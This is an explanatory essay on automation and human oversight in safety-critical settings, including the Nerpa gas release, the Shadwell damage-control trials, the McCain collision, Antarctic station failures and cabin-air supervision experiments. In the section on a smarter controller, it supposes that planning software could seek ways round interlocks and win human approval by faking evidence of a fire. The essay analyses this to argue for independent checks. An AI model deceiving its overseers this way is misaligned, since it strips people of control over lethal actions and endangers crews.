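The international fire-safety code for ships is written so that people leave before the gas is released, and it generally forbids automatic release. The gas bottles and the controls are outside the engine room, with the controls in a box marked with the name of the space. One control opens the valve to that space and the other empties the bottles, and newer systems allow them to work only in that order. Opening the box normally starts the alarm, which must sound for at least 20 seconds before any gas flows, or longer if people need more time to get out. Good practice also includes a head count by the officer in charge.

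If the box is locked, its key hangs beside it behind glass. This solves the access problem better than a five-digit code, which crews write down because they are afraid of forgetting it during a fire. Anyone can break the glass and reach the key within seconds, but nobody does so absent-mindedly, and the broken pane is visible afterwards.

The order of events also matters more than the number of steps. If opening the box starts the alarm and a mechanical timer delays the gas, the gas can't easily come before the siren. Maintaining such systems is still dangerous even with these safeguards, as two deaths near McMurdo Station in Antarctica showed in 2018. A submarine also can't copy all of the safeguards. An engine-room crew on a surface ship can walk out onto an open deck, but a submarine's crew can only move to another compartment, which on the Nerpa was also full.

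### Who should have to agree

If the reports about Grobov are right, the Nerpa's console required confirmation only from the person who had made the mistake. A second step helps when the two errors are independent, such as bumping a switch cover open and then bumping the switch, but someone who believes the console is inactive will press both buttons for the same reason. The second approval should come from a different person in a different place, ideally someone at the central control post, who can call the compartment and ask whether anything is burning.

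Checking for people is harder to automate, because a sensor error could release lethal gas into an occupied compartment or leave a fire burning in an empty one. A simpler rule would base the level of automation on how the crew are using each space. NASA's 1997 chamber software suspended carbon dioxide injection when people were in the same space as the wheat. A submarine could likewise keep automatic gas release in unstaffed machinery spaces and disable it wherever anyone sleeps, leaving foam and manual gas release there. On the Nerpa's trial voyage, with three times the normal crew, this would have meant disabling automatic release in the bow.

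### When the fire is real

All of this takes time, and fires grow fast. Fire engineers often model the early heat output as proportional to the square of the time since ignition, so a delay of d after detection at time t multiplies the output by

((t + d) / t)²

If the crew detect a fire after one minute, it grows to about 1.8 times its strength at detection during the 20-second wait in the merchant-ship rules. If they wait three minutes so that everyone can put on a breathing set, it grows to 16 times that strength, unless it runs short of fuel or air first.

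The Soviet submarine Komsomolets had a real fire in April 1989. It spread through the cable openings in the bulkheads, and a broken high-pressure air line fed it. These are about the worst conditions for a fire-suppressing gas, which has to stay in place to work. The boat sank and 42 men died. Montgomery recounts in *The Komsomolets Disaster* that breathing sets did not always protect the crew, because carbon monoxide got into the masks. A captain who remembers the Komsomolets has good reason to want the gas released quickly.

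A rough comparison shows how much delay the Nerpa could have afforded. Suppose that releasing gas at once kills 20 people, and that waiting saves them but raises by x the chance of losing the boat with all 208 aboard. Immediate release is better only if

208·x > 20

so x has to be more than about 10 per cent, and that is for a fire that is certainly real. If the alarm has an even chance of being false, waiting would have to raise the chance of loss in a real fire by more than 19 points. For a fire in a torpedo room full of weapons it might. For a single temperature reading in a dormitory, with no smoke and no report from anyone inside, it is hard to believe.

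### If the controller had been smarter

More capable software might have prevented this release. It could have checked why one reading had jumped 48 degrees while the others stayed still, and determined from the trial roster that the compartment was full of people. This is a fair argument for better diagnosis, provided the software can only advise or block a release. If it could also release the gas, it would be deciding, based on its estimate of x, when a fire justifies killing the people in a compartment.

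Crews need clean gas, an early siren and breathing sets they can use, whatever runs the console. But confidence in the interlocks depends on the controller being as simple as the Nerpa's. A fixed program doesn't look for ways round a timer, and engineers can test its response to every combination of a few inputs. Software that plans could get human approval by showing the central post convincing but false evidence of a fire. To check that evidence, the second person would need a telephone line to the compartment, or a thermometer on the bulkhead, that the software doesn't control.

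## Navy attempts to replace crew with automation

The Nerpa normally sailed with a crew of 73. An earlier class of Soviet attack submarine needed only about 30 people, because a few officers in one room controlled almost everything on board. Navies want small crews because sailors are expensive, take up space and, on a submerged submarine, use up oxygen. But crews also find leaks, fight fires and repair machinery, so a navy that removes people has to give those jobs to equipment or leave them undone.

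### The Alfa submarines

In the late 1950s, a Soviet design bureau began work on Project 705, a small submarine meant to reach 40 knots and hunt other submarines, which NATO called the Alfa class. According to the Naval Submarine League's *Alfa Class*, the designers first planned for a crew of 12, then reassessed the workload and raised the number to 18, and later to 27. After trials of the first boat, the navy added four more people. Three were warrant officers who patrolled the boat to check for leaks and other trouble. The fourth was a petty officer assigned to watch the fully automatic torpedo-loading machinery and step in if it failed.

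All the main control stations were on one deck. The helmsman steered with two joysticks, and a display continuously predicted where the boat would end up if he did everything possible to reverse his current manoeuvre. Like the reserve time that ISS crews calculate during a leak, this prediction let him see how much room he had left to act.

One engineer next to the helmsman ran the ballast tanks, pumps and compressed air. In an emergency, the same engineer sealed hatches by remote control and operated the damage-control systems, using closed-circuit television to see into compartments where nobody was on watch. During a flood, this engineer would have had to do both jobs at once. Another engineer usually ran both the reactor and the turbine.

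This left few people for repairs. If 31 people work in three watches, about ten are on duty at a time, and the control room had roughly that many stations. Any long repair would have needed people who should have been asleep. According to Covert Shores' *ALFA Class submarine*, the crew lived in the central compartment and entered the bow and stern sections only for maintenance. Some of the life support machinery was also in the central compartment, where the crew could reach it easily.

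The reactor was a bigger problem, and more sailors would not have solved it. Its coolant was a lead-bismuth mixture that turns solid below about 125°C, so it had to stay hot even in port. If it froze in the pipes, no crew could have repaired the reactor at sea. The coolant also accumulated highly radioactive polonium-210, so a leak would have endangered anyone repairing it. Army Recognition's *Russian Navy Looking at Ways to Reduce the Crew Size* adds that the coolant needed constant monitoring and regular purification, and that the boats were difficult to support at their bases. The first boat left service in 1972, after less than a year, because of a serious accident in its power plant.

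The designers gave the crew an escape capsule in the tower on top of the hull. It could carry everyone to the surface, and the navy tested it with people inside from the boat's test depth of 400 metres. Such a capsule is much easier to build for a small crew.

The Soviet Union built seven Alfas, and the last had left service by the end of 1996. The National Interest's *The Hunt for the Next Red October* calls the class "a technological bridge too far" and cites safety as a major concern. But the Alfas combined extensive automation with a new reactor, a titanium hull and very little space, so their failure is weak evidence about the automation itself. A Russian naval source quoted in The Barents Observer's *Hunter for Red October plans for comeback* still wanted a highly automated submarine, but one of normal size that used proven technology. The source suggested starting with a crew of 50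 to 55 and later reducing it to between 30 and 40. Starting with more people than the final design needs seems wise, given that the Alfa's designers had to more than double their first estimate of the crew size.

### Real fires on the ex-USS Shadwell

The US Navy assigned 105 people on a modern destroyer to damage control, which means fighting fires and floods and keeping the ship usable. Its Damage Control – Automation for Reduced Manning programme (DC-ARM) aimed to cut that number. The Naval Research Laboratory tested the equipment on the ex-USS Shadwell, a retired landing ship in Mobile, Alabama, where it could light real fires. *DC-ARM Final Demonstration Report* (Williams, Farley and colleagues, 2003) describes three rounds of tests.

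In 1998, sailors used existing equipment with better procedures, and the laboratory concluded that 70 people could do the work of 105. In 2000, it added new sensors, along with pumps and valves that an officer could operate remotely. In 2001, it had a supervisory computer operate some of the pumps and valves automatically.

Each new fire detector combined several sensors, and a neural network used their readings to estimate the probability of a fire. It gave a warning at 75 per cent and an alarm after three estimates in a row above 85 per cent. The supervisory computer monitored each room through thermometers, cameras and door sensors, and high-pressure nozzles could fill a room with fine water mist.

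The designers paid particular attention to the fire main, the pipe that supplies seawater to the hoses. If an explosion breaks it, the hoses lose pressure and the escaping water floods the ship. The test ship's fire main had 17 valves for isolating damaged sections. Eight of them were "smart valves", with their own pressure sensors and processors, and could detect a break and close without instructions from anywhere else. The central computer could find breaks faster by balancing the flows through each section:

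leak = flow in − flow out

In 2001, the computer therefore did this job and the valves' own logic was the backup.

For the four "wartime" trials in September 2001, the test team simulated a missile hit. They opened holes between decks, jammed doors, lit fuel sprays and stacks of wood, and fed the computer false readings from supposedly damaged sensors. The hottest room reached more than 600°C near the ceiling. Sailors from the fleet fought the fires under a damage control officer, who sat at screens elsewhere on the ship.

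| Task | 1998, existing equipment | 2000, remote control | 2001, automated | Who started it in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the damaged area | 18 min | 3 s | 5–21 s | Software |
| Set up water mist in surrounding rooms | Not installed | About 2–2½ min | 14–32 s | Software, without approval |
| Isolate the broken fire main | 13 min | 1 min 48 s | 57 s–1 min 38 s | Software, without approval |
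| Post people with hoses around the fire | 13–19 min | About 6 min | 3–8 min | Officer, on the software's advice |
| Put out the main fires | 62 min | 40 min | About 37 min | Officer and fire teams |

The officer could override the automatic actions. A person also had to switch on the smoke extraction fans and decide when to send people into danger.

Most of the improvement came before the software was allowed to act alone. Switching from manual work to remote control saved more than 11 minutes on the broken fire main. Removing the need for a human command saved only about 26 seconds more there, and about two minutes on the water mist. The test planners expected fire to start spreading into neighbouring rooms about ten minutes after the hit, so an officer giving the commands would still have been fast enough. According to Williams and colleagues, automation also freed the officer to concentrate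 on fighting the main fire. That is a good reason to automate, and it can be done without giving the software final authority.

People still did the slowest work. Fire teams had to cut or force their way into the burning rooms, and in one trial they took 17 minutes to plug a flooding leak after finding it. The laboratory wanted the main fires out within 33 minutes and narrowly missed that target. Air supply also limits such work, because a team member's breathing set lasts only 20 to 30 minutes, according to Sajdak and Skahen in *Recoverability Effectiveness by In-situ Automation of Distributed System Designs*. They say crews in 1998 needed over 20 minutes to isolate the fire main, while the laboratory's final report gives 13. By their figures, the first team had to leave before it had done much to stop the fire spreading.

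### What the test software got wrong

In the last wartime trial, the test team secretly shut off the water to the mist nozzles in one of the sleeping areas. The computer sent the command for mist there, but the valve sent no signal back and nothing measured the flow, so the control room had no direct sign that the nozzles were dry. Smoke blocked the camera, and the room reached almost 300°C before the fire died down. The officer worked out that the mist had failed and sent people with hoses to the passage outside. In the previous trial, a valve for the same room had stuck by accident, and no mist came out for 16 minutes.

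NASA's water plant software avoided this gap by checking valve positions. An oxygen supply needs the same check, and preferably a flow meter, because the valve can be open when the tank is empty.

The computer also reported three fires that did not exist, because electrical interference caused sudden jumps in temperature readings. In one case it switched the mist in a repair centre to its fire-fighting setting. The officer looked at the video, saw no fire and switched it back. This was a good use of an override, but there was also time to correct the mistake safely, because mist can damage electronics but doesn't poison people as the Nerpa's gas did. Software can reasonably have more freedom to act when a false alarm would harm only equipment.

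The sailors also made mistakes. Twice, when investigators reported a hot door or a hot room, control room staff recorded a fire that wasn't there. A supervisor that accepts every human report would repeat these errors, so it should keep reports separate from sensor readings and show the officer where they disagree.

Five smaller "peacetime" tests gave mixed results for the new fire detectors. They usually raised the alarm before ordinary smoke detectors, in one case by almost a minute and a half, but an ordinary detector detected one smouldering cable more than nine minutes before the new one did. Neither kind responded to diesel exhaust or to two dozen Pop-Tarts toasted on a high setting, and both gave false alarms for grinding and welding. The officer on watch checked the video during the grinding and sent nobody, but during the welding the video arrived too late and a team went unnecessarily.

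The laboratory concluded that 45 people could handle a destroyer's damage control, but it tested only 24 of them, about half, against one missile hit at a time. The trials also assumed that electrical power was available, that the computer network had repaired itself, and that everyone in the damage control teams had survived. The patterns of false sensor readings were educated guesses, and the supervisory system sometimes locked up. The tests are strong evidence that automation helps trained people to contain a fire, but weaker evidence that a ship can safely operate with 60 fewer of them. A fire that destroyed the network would disable the automation when the crew needed the missing people.

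### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, killing ten of the destroyer's sailors. The destroyer's steering was working, but the crew had lost track of which console controlled it.

The navy had installed a new touch-screen control system on the ship to reduce the number of sailors needed to guide it, according to Longreads' summary of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. One person could steer and control the engines from a single console. At 5:19 that morning, in a busy shipping lane, the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to do both. The captain ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the throttles at the next console, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

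While transferring the throttles, the sailors accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to counter the current. The transfer centred it, and the ship began to turn slowly left. When the wheel stopped responding, the helmsman reported that the ship had lost steering. Nobody thought to check the next console, which was within arm's reach. The Diplomat (2017) reports five needless transfers of steering between three stations over the next two minutes.

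The transfer had also unlinked the two propellers' throttles. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman reduced power only on the left side, which made the ship turn left faster. Sailors at an emergency station in the stern then took over the steering and briefly turned the rudder further left. The ships collided at about 5:24.

The bridge had an emergency override button that would have returned steering to the helmsman, and pressing it was the first step in the procedure for lost steering. *The Blame Root Cause* (Paradies, 2019) explains why nobody pressed it in time. The helmsman and the other enlisted sailors had been trained to believe it sent control to the stern. The officer of the deck thought it put the steering into manual mode, which she believed was already on, so she skipped the step. The helmsman eventually pressed the button to give control to the stern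 and found that he had it himself. He turned the rudder hard right, but it was too late.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded that pressing the override button at the start would probably have prevented the collision. The override had its own control, was within reach and worked when someone finally used it. As designed, it would largely meet NASA's override rule. A drill could test whether a tired crew presses the right button when a control is disabled without warning.

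### Taking control without permission

The ship was in "backup manual" mode, which offered the least computer assistance. In the computer-assisted mode, another console could take the steering only if the helmsman agreed. Backup manual removed that safeguard, so any other station could take control through a menu, according to a navy report quoted by Paradies (2017). This made it easier to lose control by accident, even though a crew that distrusts its automation will naturally prefer a mode called "manual".

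A station sometimes needs to be able to take control without permission, such as when a fire or toxic gas has knocked out the person at the main console. Designers could require both stations to agree to a routine transfer and provide a separate emergency button that immediately gives control to whoever presses it. Every console should also show which one has control. A crew could take much longer than the McCain's to notice a mistaken transfer of oxygen control, because the air changes slowly and feels normal at first even if the controller is holding the wrong target.

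The US Navy blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures, although it also found that nobody on the bridge had been properly trained to use the console during a steering emergency. The NTSB put more of the responsibility on the navy. It concluded that the probable cause was the navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, also include severe fatigue among the bridge crew and a touch-screen design that made their mistakes more likely.

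The NTSB's account is more convincing because better discipline would not have given the crew information they lacked. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that the navy's manual did not fully explain how to split steering and thrust between consoles in backup mode, and did not mention the button that linked the throttles.

In 2019, the navy decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones. Paradies quotes Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who said of the complicated design that "just because you can doesn't mean you should". With two levers side by side, a sailor can see and feel that only one has moved. The levers would probably have prevented the throttle mistake, but control of the steering could still have gone to the wrong console. Because of that risk, the navy also warned ships not to use the manual mode.

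The navy had cut one sailor per watch, but the captain needed that sailor back as soon as traffic grew heavy. *Development of Fire Fighting & Damage Control automation* describes a similar problem with the systems that run machinery on modern warships. Operating a whole ship from one system takes extensive knowledge and experience, and the mental load is highest when something fails. A crew sized for an ordinary day may therefore be too small during a failure, even if the automation works as designed.

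### How submarines manage their air

Modern nuclear submarines make oxygen by splitting water, as the space station does. Many remove carbon dioxide with an amine solution, which absorbs the gas when cool and releases it when heated, so that pumps can send it overboard. Catalytic burners remove hydrogen and carbon monoxide. On American boats, a central analyser samples air from different parts of the hull and uses a mass spectrometer to identify gases by the mass of their molecules. Sailors also use portable detectors, which would reveal a fault in the central analyser. They watch the readings and adjust the equipment, so the automation mostly controls individual machines.

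In 2007 the US National Research Council published carbon dioxide measurements from ten American attack submarines. The average was 4,100 parts per million, or about 3.1 mmHg at normal pressure, which is slightly above NASA's one-hour limit of 3 mmHg. The highest reading was 11,300 parts per million, or 8.6 mmHg. If 130 people shared 3,000 cubic metres of air and the scrubbers stopped, carbon dioxide would take about seven hours to rise from the average to the highest reading, according to the formula used for the ISS. A sailor would have ample time to start a second scrubber, and a submarine near the surface can also draw in fresh air through a mast.

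A submarine under ice may not be able to surface. In March 2007, an oxygen candle exploded aboard the British submarine HMS Tireless while it was under the Arctic ice, killing two sailors. Submarines carry these canisters, which release oxygen through a hot chemical reaction, as a backup because they need no complicated controls. Investigators thought oil had probably contaminated the one that exploded. Simple backups avoid software faults, but crews still have to store and inspect them properly.

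Recent naval AI for machinery has mostly given advice. The US Navy installed its Enterprise Remote Monitoring software aboard the destroyer USS Fitzgerald to detect early signs of failure in sensor readings so that sailors can plan repairs. Similar software could help maintain a submarine's scrubbers without controlling them. If it missed a worn pump, the existing alarms would still work.

Outsiders can't easily judge how far navies have gone beyond this on submarines. The general design of the air equipment and the exposure limits are public, but the United States restricts technical information about its naval reactors, which power the equipment, and navies rarely publish detailed control logic or fault records for submarines in service. Navies haven't published the sort of record that NASA has for the ISS, such as how often automatic responses were false and how often people had to reverse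 them. Without it, a submarine's good safety record could reflect reliable software, a large and well-trained crew, or both.

The US defence research agency DARPA developed USX-1 Defiant, a 55-metre surface ship that began sea trials in 2025, to operate without ever having people on board. It therefore needs no cabins, drinking water or breathable air. It still has the Alfa's repair problem because nobody can mend a pump in mid-ocean, so its designers rely on spare capacity and machinery that keeps working after some of it fails. If all of it fails, the navy loses only a ship, so engineers can let Defiant's software run the machinery unattended and learn from its failures, which they could not responsibly do with a crew's air supply.

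## Antarctic stations in winter

The air outside an Antarctic station is breathable, so people there depend on machines mainly for warmth and for turning snow into water. If the heating fails in winter, they have to fix it themselves, because cold, darkness and distance may keep everyone else away for months.

Vostok, a Russian station high on the inland ice sheet, is the extreme case. Russia's Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute (AARI, 2017) reports that temperatures there stay below −55°C from 25 February to 12 November. That rules out transport by air or land for 260 days. In summer, tractor trains bring supplies from Progress, a coastal station that AARI says is 1,350 km away.

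The air at Vostok has barely enough oxygen. The average pressure is 466 mmHg, so the inspired oxygen pressure is (466 − 47) × 0.21, or about 88 mmHg. NASA's standard for spacecraft allows indefinite exposure to 127 mmHg. Most people adapt, but Gateway to Russia's *How do Russians survive in extreme polar conditions?* quotes an expedition member who saw a man fall ill within minutes of arriving and believed he would have died within days if a plane had not taken him out.

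### Flights in the dark

Aircraft can reach McMurdo, the main American station, in winter because it is on the coast and has an ice runway. In August 2025 the Royal New Zealand Air Force flew out three people who needed medical care. According to the New Zealand Defence Force, McMurdo's winter staff had to groom the runway before the plane could leave Christchurch. The pilots landed with night-vision goggles, and past a certain point on the flight south they had no other airfield to divert to. They kept the engines running while refuelling because the cold might have prevented a restart. The mission took 19.5 hours.

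The air force had first used the goggles for an Antarctic evacuation in July 2021 (New Zealand Defence Force, *RNZAF carries out medevac from Antarctica*, 2021). It used them again in June 2024, on a flight that the Defence Force's *RNZAF carries out Antarctica winter medical evacuation flight* (2024) ranks among the most dangerous outside combat. In April 2026 the crew flew a patient out in the last daylight of the season (New Zealand Defence Force, *Successful Antarctica medical evacuation flight during final sunset*).

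An Australian airliner flew from Hobart on 31 July 2026 to retrieve a US expeditioner from Antarctica. It landed after five hours in complete darkness, with temperatures as low as −43°C, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *AAD retrieves US expeditioner from Antarctica in challenging midwinter rescue*. Mendoza reports for CNN that the request for help came on 28 July and that severe weather delayed a first attempt the next day. Evacuating one patient therefore took about three days from the request, with an aircraft and crew available.

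All of these flights relied on a working station to prepare the runway and supply fuel. If a fire destroyed McMurdo's power plant, the staff might be unable to do that work, and far more than three people would need to be flown out.

### How long a building stays warm

A building that loses its heating cools roughly according to

T(t) = T_out + (T₀ − T_out) · exp(−t/τ)

where T₀ is the starting temperature inside, T_out is the temperature outside and τ is a time constant. Thicker insulation makes τ longer, and so does a heavier building, which stores more heat. For a light hut τ might be 24 hours. If it is 20°C inside and −60°C outside, the hut reaches freezing point after 24 × ln(80/60), or about seven hours, and −20°C after about 17.

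That is much longer than people would have after a gas release, and long enough to think and try several repairs. But it is far shorter than 260 days, so someone at the station has to restore at least some of the heat.

### Vostok, 1982

At four in the morning on 12 April 1982, a fire broke out in Vostok's diesel power plant. Gateway to Russia attributes the fire to a short circuit. The extinguisher failed in the cold, and without smoke masks the men could not get close enough to smother the fire with snow. Within 15 minutes it had destroyed all three engines and their backups, according to The Conversation's *Building a telescope in the coldest place on Earth*. The fire also killed Aleksei Karpenko, who ran the plant. AARI reports 20 survivors, while The Conversation reports 19.

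The heating, the kitchen stove and the electric snow melter stopped. Gateway to Russia says the men later chose to stay at the station, but by AARI's dates they could not have left, because the last possible transport had gone in February.

Someone remembered a diesel generator at a disused drilling rig nearby. The men dragged it to the living quarters, and Boris Moiseev, a drilling specialist, got it running. It produced 16 kW, enough for the radio and lights. Once they could call Moscow, officials there assembled mechanics who had wintered at Vostok, and the mechanics remembered a second engine that had been scrapped and was buried in the snow. Restoring it took two months. Moscow could help with a slow-moving problem by supplying knowledge that the men at Vostok lacked, even though it couldn't operate anything there.

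Melting snow for drinking water took very little of the generator's power. At NASA's minimum of 2.5 litres per person a day, 20 men need 50 litres. Turning a kilogram of snow at −60°C into water at 10°C takes about 500 kilojoules, so the average load is 290 watts, less than 2 per cent of 16 kW.

Heating was a much bigger load, and the men burned fuel directly for it. They had one stove and built five more out of gas cylinders. Gateway to Russia reports 25 to 30°C beside a stove and 0°C two metres away, whereas Kallis writes in *Maailma külmarekordil on juubel* (2013), an Estonian article on Vostok's cold record, that the huts never got above freezing. Both could be true of different parts of a room. For extra light, the men made candles from paraffin and asbestos rope.

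Staying alive also took long hours outdoors. Station rules forbade working outside for more than ten minutes at a stretch below −70°C. After the fire, the men once had to work for seven hours without a break at −50 to −60°C. The expedition's leaders cancelled all the research, but Vello Park, the meteorologist, carried on with the weather readings. By Kallis's account, the readings lapsed for only a day. A tractor train arrived from the coast after 227 days.

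### What still works without electricity

Vostok had spare engines, but one fire could reach them all. A similar shared weakness, on a smaller scale, disabled the space station's Russian computers in 2007. The design for a new Vostok station puts four 200 kW generators in the middle of the building and two more apart from it, according to AARI's *Science and Projects*. The separate pair protects the station better than two more generators beside the first four would, because one fire is less likely to reach all six.

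An override would not have helped the men in 1982, because they had no working equipment left to control. They needed fuel, tools, scrap metal, an engine that the fire could not reach and someone who knew how to repair it. They were partly lucky, because nobody had left the drilling generator or the buried engine there as a backup. A station that cleared out unused equipment more strictly, or used software to manage its stores, might have shipped both home years earlier.

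A modern station would have to include backups that work without its main power supply. A boiler with an electric pump, an electric burner and a computerised thermostat stops working in a power cut, even if it has plenty of fuel, so the station also needs a plain stove with a chimney. It needs an engine that people can start by hand in the cold and a radio with its own battery, both in a separate building. The crew could test all this in summer, while planes are still flying, by cutting the power for a day and seeing whether they can stay warm, melt snow and call for help.

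### Rationing electricity at Princess Elisabeth

Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station runs on wind and sunlight, with batteries for calm or dark spells and a diesel generator for emergencies. People live there only in summer, so it is poor evidence about winter survival. But its software already allocates electricity among users, which a winter station short of fuel would also have to do.

The controller is an industrial computer that follows fixed rules. It monitors more than 2,000 points on the station's electrical system, according to pv magazine (2023). To use a socket, a person first presses a switch beside it. If the controller detects enough power for a request of that priority, the switch turns green. Otherwise it stays red and the person waits, according to *Micro Smart Grid* by the International Polar Foundation, which operates the station.

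Safety and security come first, followed by station operations and research, with entertainment last. Some priorities change with the time of day. ZME Science gives a more detailed order, in which fire alarms, surgery, the commander's office and the satellite link rank above food and water, and computers and ordinary lights rank last.

That ranking is sensible for an hour or two, since people can wait for a drink but should not be without a fire alarm. Over a longer shortage a fixed list can go wrong. What matters then is each job's slack:

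slack = time until harm − time needed to prevent it

If the water tank will last ten hours and refilling it takes four, the snow melter can wait six hours. After that, it should move ahead of equipment that can still wait, even if that equipment started higher on the list. The label on a request can also mislead the controller. If the controller set priority by socket, it would treat a medical pump plugged in in the recreation room as entertainment equipment.

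According to the International Polar Foundation's *“Zero Emission” Objective Achieved*, Laborelec, a research centre of the energy company GDF Suez, designed the system. It can re-rank requests for power in a fire or medical emergency. Staff in Belgium can also operate the station remotely by satellite. The foundation does not explain who may change the rules, or whether someone at the station can force a red switch to green. This hardly matters for a kettle, but people at the station need a way to override the software to power a heater in a sick person's room.

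Giving the crew a way to manage power without the controller is harder than fitting a bypass switch to every socket. Equipment at the station could draw about ten times as much power as the station produces, compared with about three times on an ordinary network. The foundation calls this three times more efficient, but each appliance still uses the same amount of energy, and the gain is that more equipment can share a small supply. If the controller failed and left every socket on, a little over a tenth of the equipment could overload the supply. If it failed and left every socket off, even the essential equipment would stop. Designers should therefore put the fire alarms, water and some heating on circuits that stay on without the controller, and give the crew a printed list of how much power everything else draws so that they can ration it by hand.

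Winter stations have a strong incentive to adopt similar software. Skarvelis-Kazakos and a co-author simulated better energy management at South Africa's SANAE IV station in 2018, including a controller for heating loads and a scheme for shifting demand. In the simulation, fuel use fell by 8.3 per cent, or 21,876 litres of diesel a year. Keeping the saved fuel in reserve would help a party cut off for longer than planned, provided they can still burn it when the controller is down.

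### Halley VI without people

The British Antarctic Survey used to staff its Halley VI station, which stands on a floating ice shelf, all year. When cracks made the nearby ice unpredictable, it began withdrawing everyone for the winter so that nobody would face a slow evacuation. The survey thought the station itself was probably safe, but BBC News' *UK's Halley Antarctic base in third winter shutdown* reports that it considered evacuation flights in darkness and bad weather an unnecessary risk.

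The survey then automated the research. In 2019 the summer team left a microturbine, a small gas turbine that generates electricity, in a temperature-controlled container. It can produce 30 kW but ran at about 9 kW, and engineers can control it from Cambridge, according to BBGA's *Engineers successfully automate science from remote Antarctic station*. That winter, for the first time, the station collected climate, ozone and space weather measurements with no one there. The survey added more automated systems in the 2021/22 season, according to MercoPress' *Automation in place at BAS Halley VI Research Station* (2022). Barningham (2023), who managed the project, reports that the turbine had run successfully since 2019 and cut fuel use by about 75 per cent.

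David Vaughan, the survey's science director, described the risk of relying on one turbine in BBC News' *'Jet in a box' powers remote Halley Antarctic base*: "If the turbine falls over, we lose all power". Four years later, a standby turbine was still only planned. Relying on one turbine would be reckless for a winter party, but it is reasonable for instruments. If it stops, the survey loses some months of data and perhaps some equipment, and a team can repair it in November, so off is again a safe state for the station.

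The automation at an empty station also has less to do, since it needn't supply drinking water, keep bedrooms warm or decide which of two people has the better claim to power. But an empty station is harder to run in one way, because nobody is there to bring over a spare generator. Halley's record therefore shows that a small power plant can run unattended through an Antarctic winter, but it is little evidence of whether software could look after people there. The same limit will apply to evidence from a Mars habitat that runs empty before its crew arrive.

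### Two deaths at Mount Newall

Even an unstaffed site needs people to visit and maintain it. Two fire technicians died after a helicopter took them to one such site on 12 December 2018, in the Antarctic summer. They had gone to Mount Newall, about 100 km from McMurdo, to service the carbon dioxide fire-suppression system in an unstaffed container that held a generator, fuel, batteries and communications equipment. When the pilot went to check on them at 1:45 pm, he heard a faint alarm and could not open the door. A minute later he got it partly open and saw one of the men on the floor.

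The National Science Foundation's *Board of Investigation Final Report* (2019) concluded that someone had almost certainly released the gas by hand and by accident. Smoke and heat detectors, and pull handles at the door and the emergency window, could trigger the system after a delay that gave people time to leave, but a lever on the gas cylinder itself released the gas without delay. The cylinders stood inside the room they protected, which the rules allowed when the system was installed but have since prohibited for new systems.

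A safety pin should have stopped anyone from knocking the lever, but the pin was out. Many staff believed the pin should be in during maintenance and out to "arm" the system. A handwritten note at the site gave the wrong normal position, and the manufacturer's instructions were unclear. Investigators also found the pin out at Bull Pass, where the same two men had serviced a similar system that morning, so a mistaken belief is a better explanation than momentary carelessness. Both men had worked mostly on fire alarms and had little or no training on carbon dioxide systems. The last documented service was in January 2013.

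The board believes that the men tried to leave and that the gas pressure held the door shut. Antarctic doors often open inwards so that drifting snow can't trap people inside. With a 2.5-metre ceiling, the container would hold about 96 cubic metres of air, close to the volume of the example cabin. Without leaks or cooling from the expanding gas, 1.8 kg of carbon dioxide would raise the pressure by 1 kPa. This would put a force of 1,600 newtons on a door of 1.6 square metres. Someone pulling the handle would have to overcome about half of that, the weight of an 80 kg person. A merchant ship would release about 71 kg of gas into a space that size. The position of the man just inside the door fits the board's account, although it may have been his body that blocked the pilot.

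Air pressure holds an inward-opening hatch shut, which is a good safeguard against a vacuum, but at Mount Newall it probably trapped two people who needed to get out. Similarly, the lever worked without the detectors or their electronics, as a manual control should, but it also bypassed the delay that protected people in the room.

The board thought that lockout valves, which physically block the gas during maintenance, might have prevented the deaths, but the container had none. With one outside the door, visitors could shut off the gas before going in and turn it back on after leaving.

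## Experiments on people supervising automated life support

Since the 1990s, psychologists have presented dozens of people with the same fault in a simulated spacecraft air system. Such experiments can be used to estimate how often trained people misread an automated system, which we can't estimate from a single accident with one tired crew, such as the collision of the USS John S. McCain. Many people in the experiments accepted a wrong diagnosis from software, sometimes just after looking at the readings that contradicted it.

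### A spacecraft cabin on a desktop computer

The simulator is the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), which psychologists developed with funding from ESA. *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) describes its five linked subsystems, for oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Automatic controllers normally keep all five in range. When a valve leaks or a controller fails, the participant has to find the cause, order a repair that takes a minute, and run the affected part by hand in the meantime. Small chores, such as recording a tank level at fixed intervals, also take up the participant's attention.

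The oxygen limits are fairly realistic. At the lowest permitted pressure (970 millibars, or 728 mmHg) and the lowest permitted oxygen (19 per cent), the inspired oxygen is (728 − 47) × 0.19, or about 129 mmHg, just above the 127 mmHg that NASA allows indefinitely. The carbon dioxide limit of 1.5 per cent is looser, at nearly four times NASA's one-hour limit. Events also run much faster than in a real cabin. The four people in the example cabin would take about 15 hours to use enough oxygen to cross the simulator's permitted range, whereas a CAMS fault lasts five to ten minutes.

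A later version, AutoCAMS, added a software aid that diagnoses faults. To check a diagnosis, the participant clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then shows its reading for ten seconds. The program records every click, so researchers know which readings a participant opened before accepting the aid's advice.

### How much the software should do

*Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of automation. At the low level, a computerised guide helped people find the fault themselves. At the medium level, the software diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery. At the high level, it also carried out the recovery, subject to the person's approval or veto. In a tenth of the trials, the software's help failed completely.

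While the automated help worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and felt less burdened. When it failed, those used to the medium level of automation slowed down more than those used to the high level, which the researchers had not expected. Records of what people looked at suggest this happened because people who didn't have to carry out the recovery spent the spare time studying the fault. Lorenz and colleagues add that this depends on a display that makes the relevant readings easy to find. *Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman, 2002), published the same year, reported that combining the displays improved both what people looked at and what they decided.

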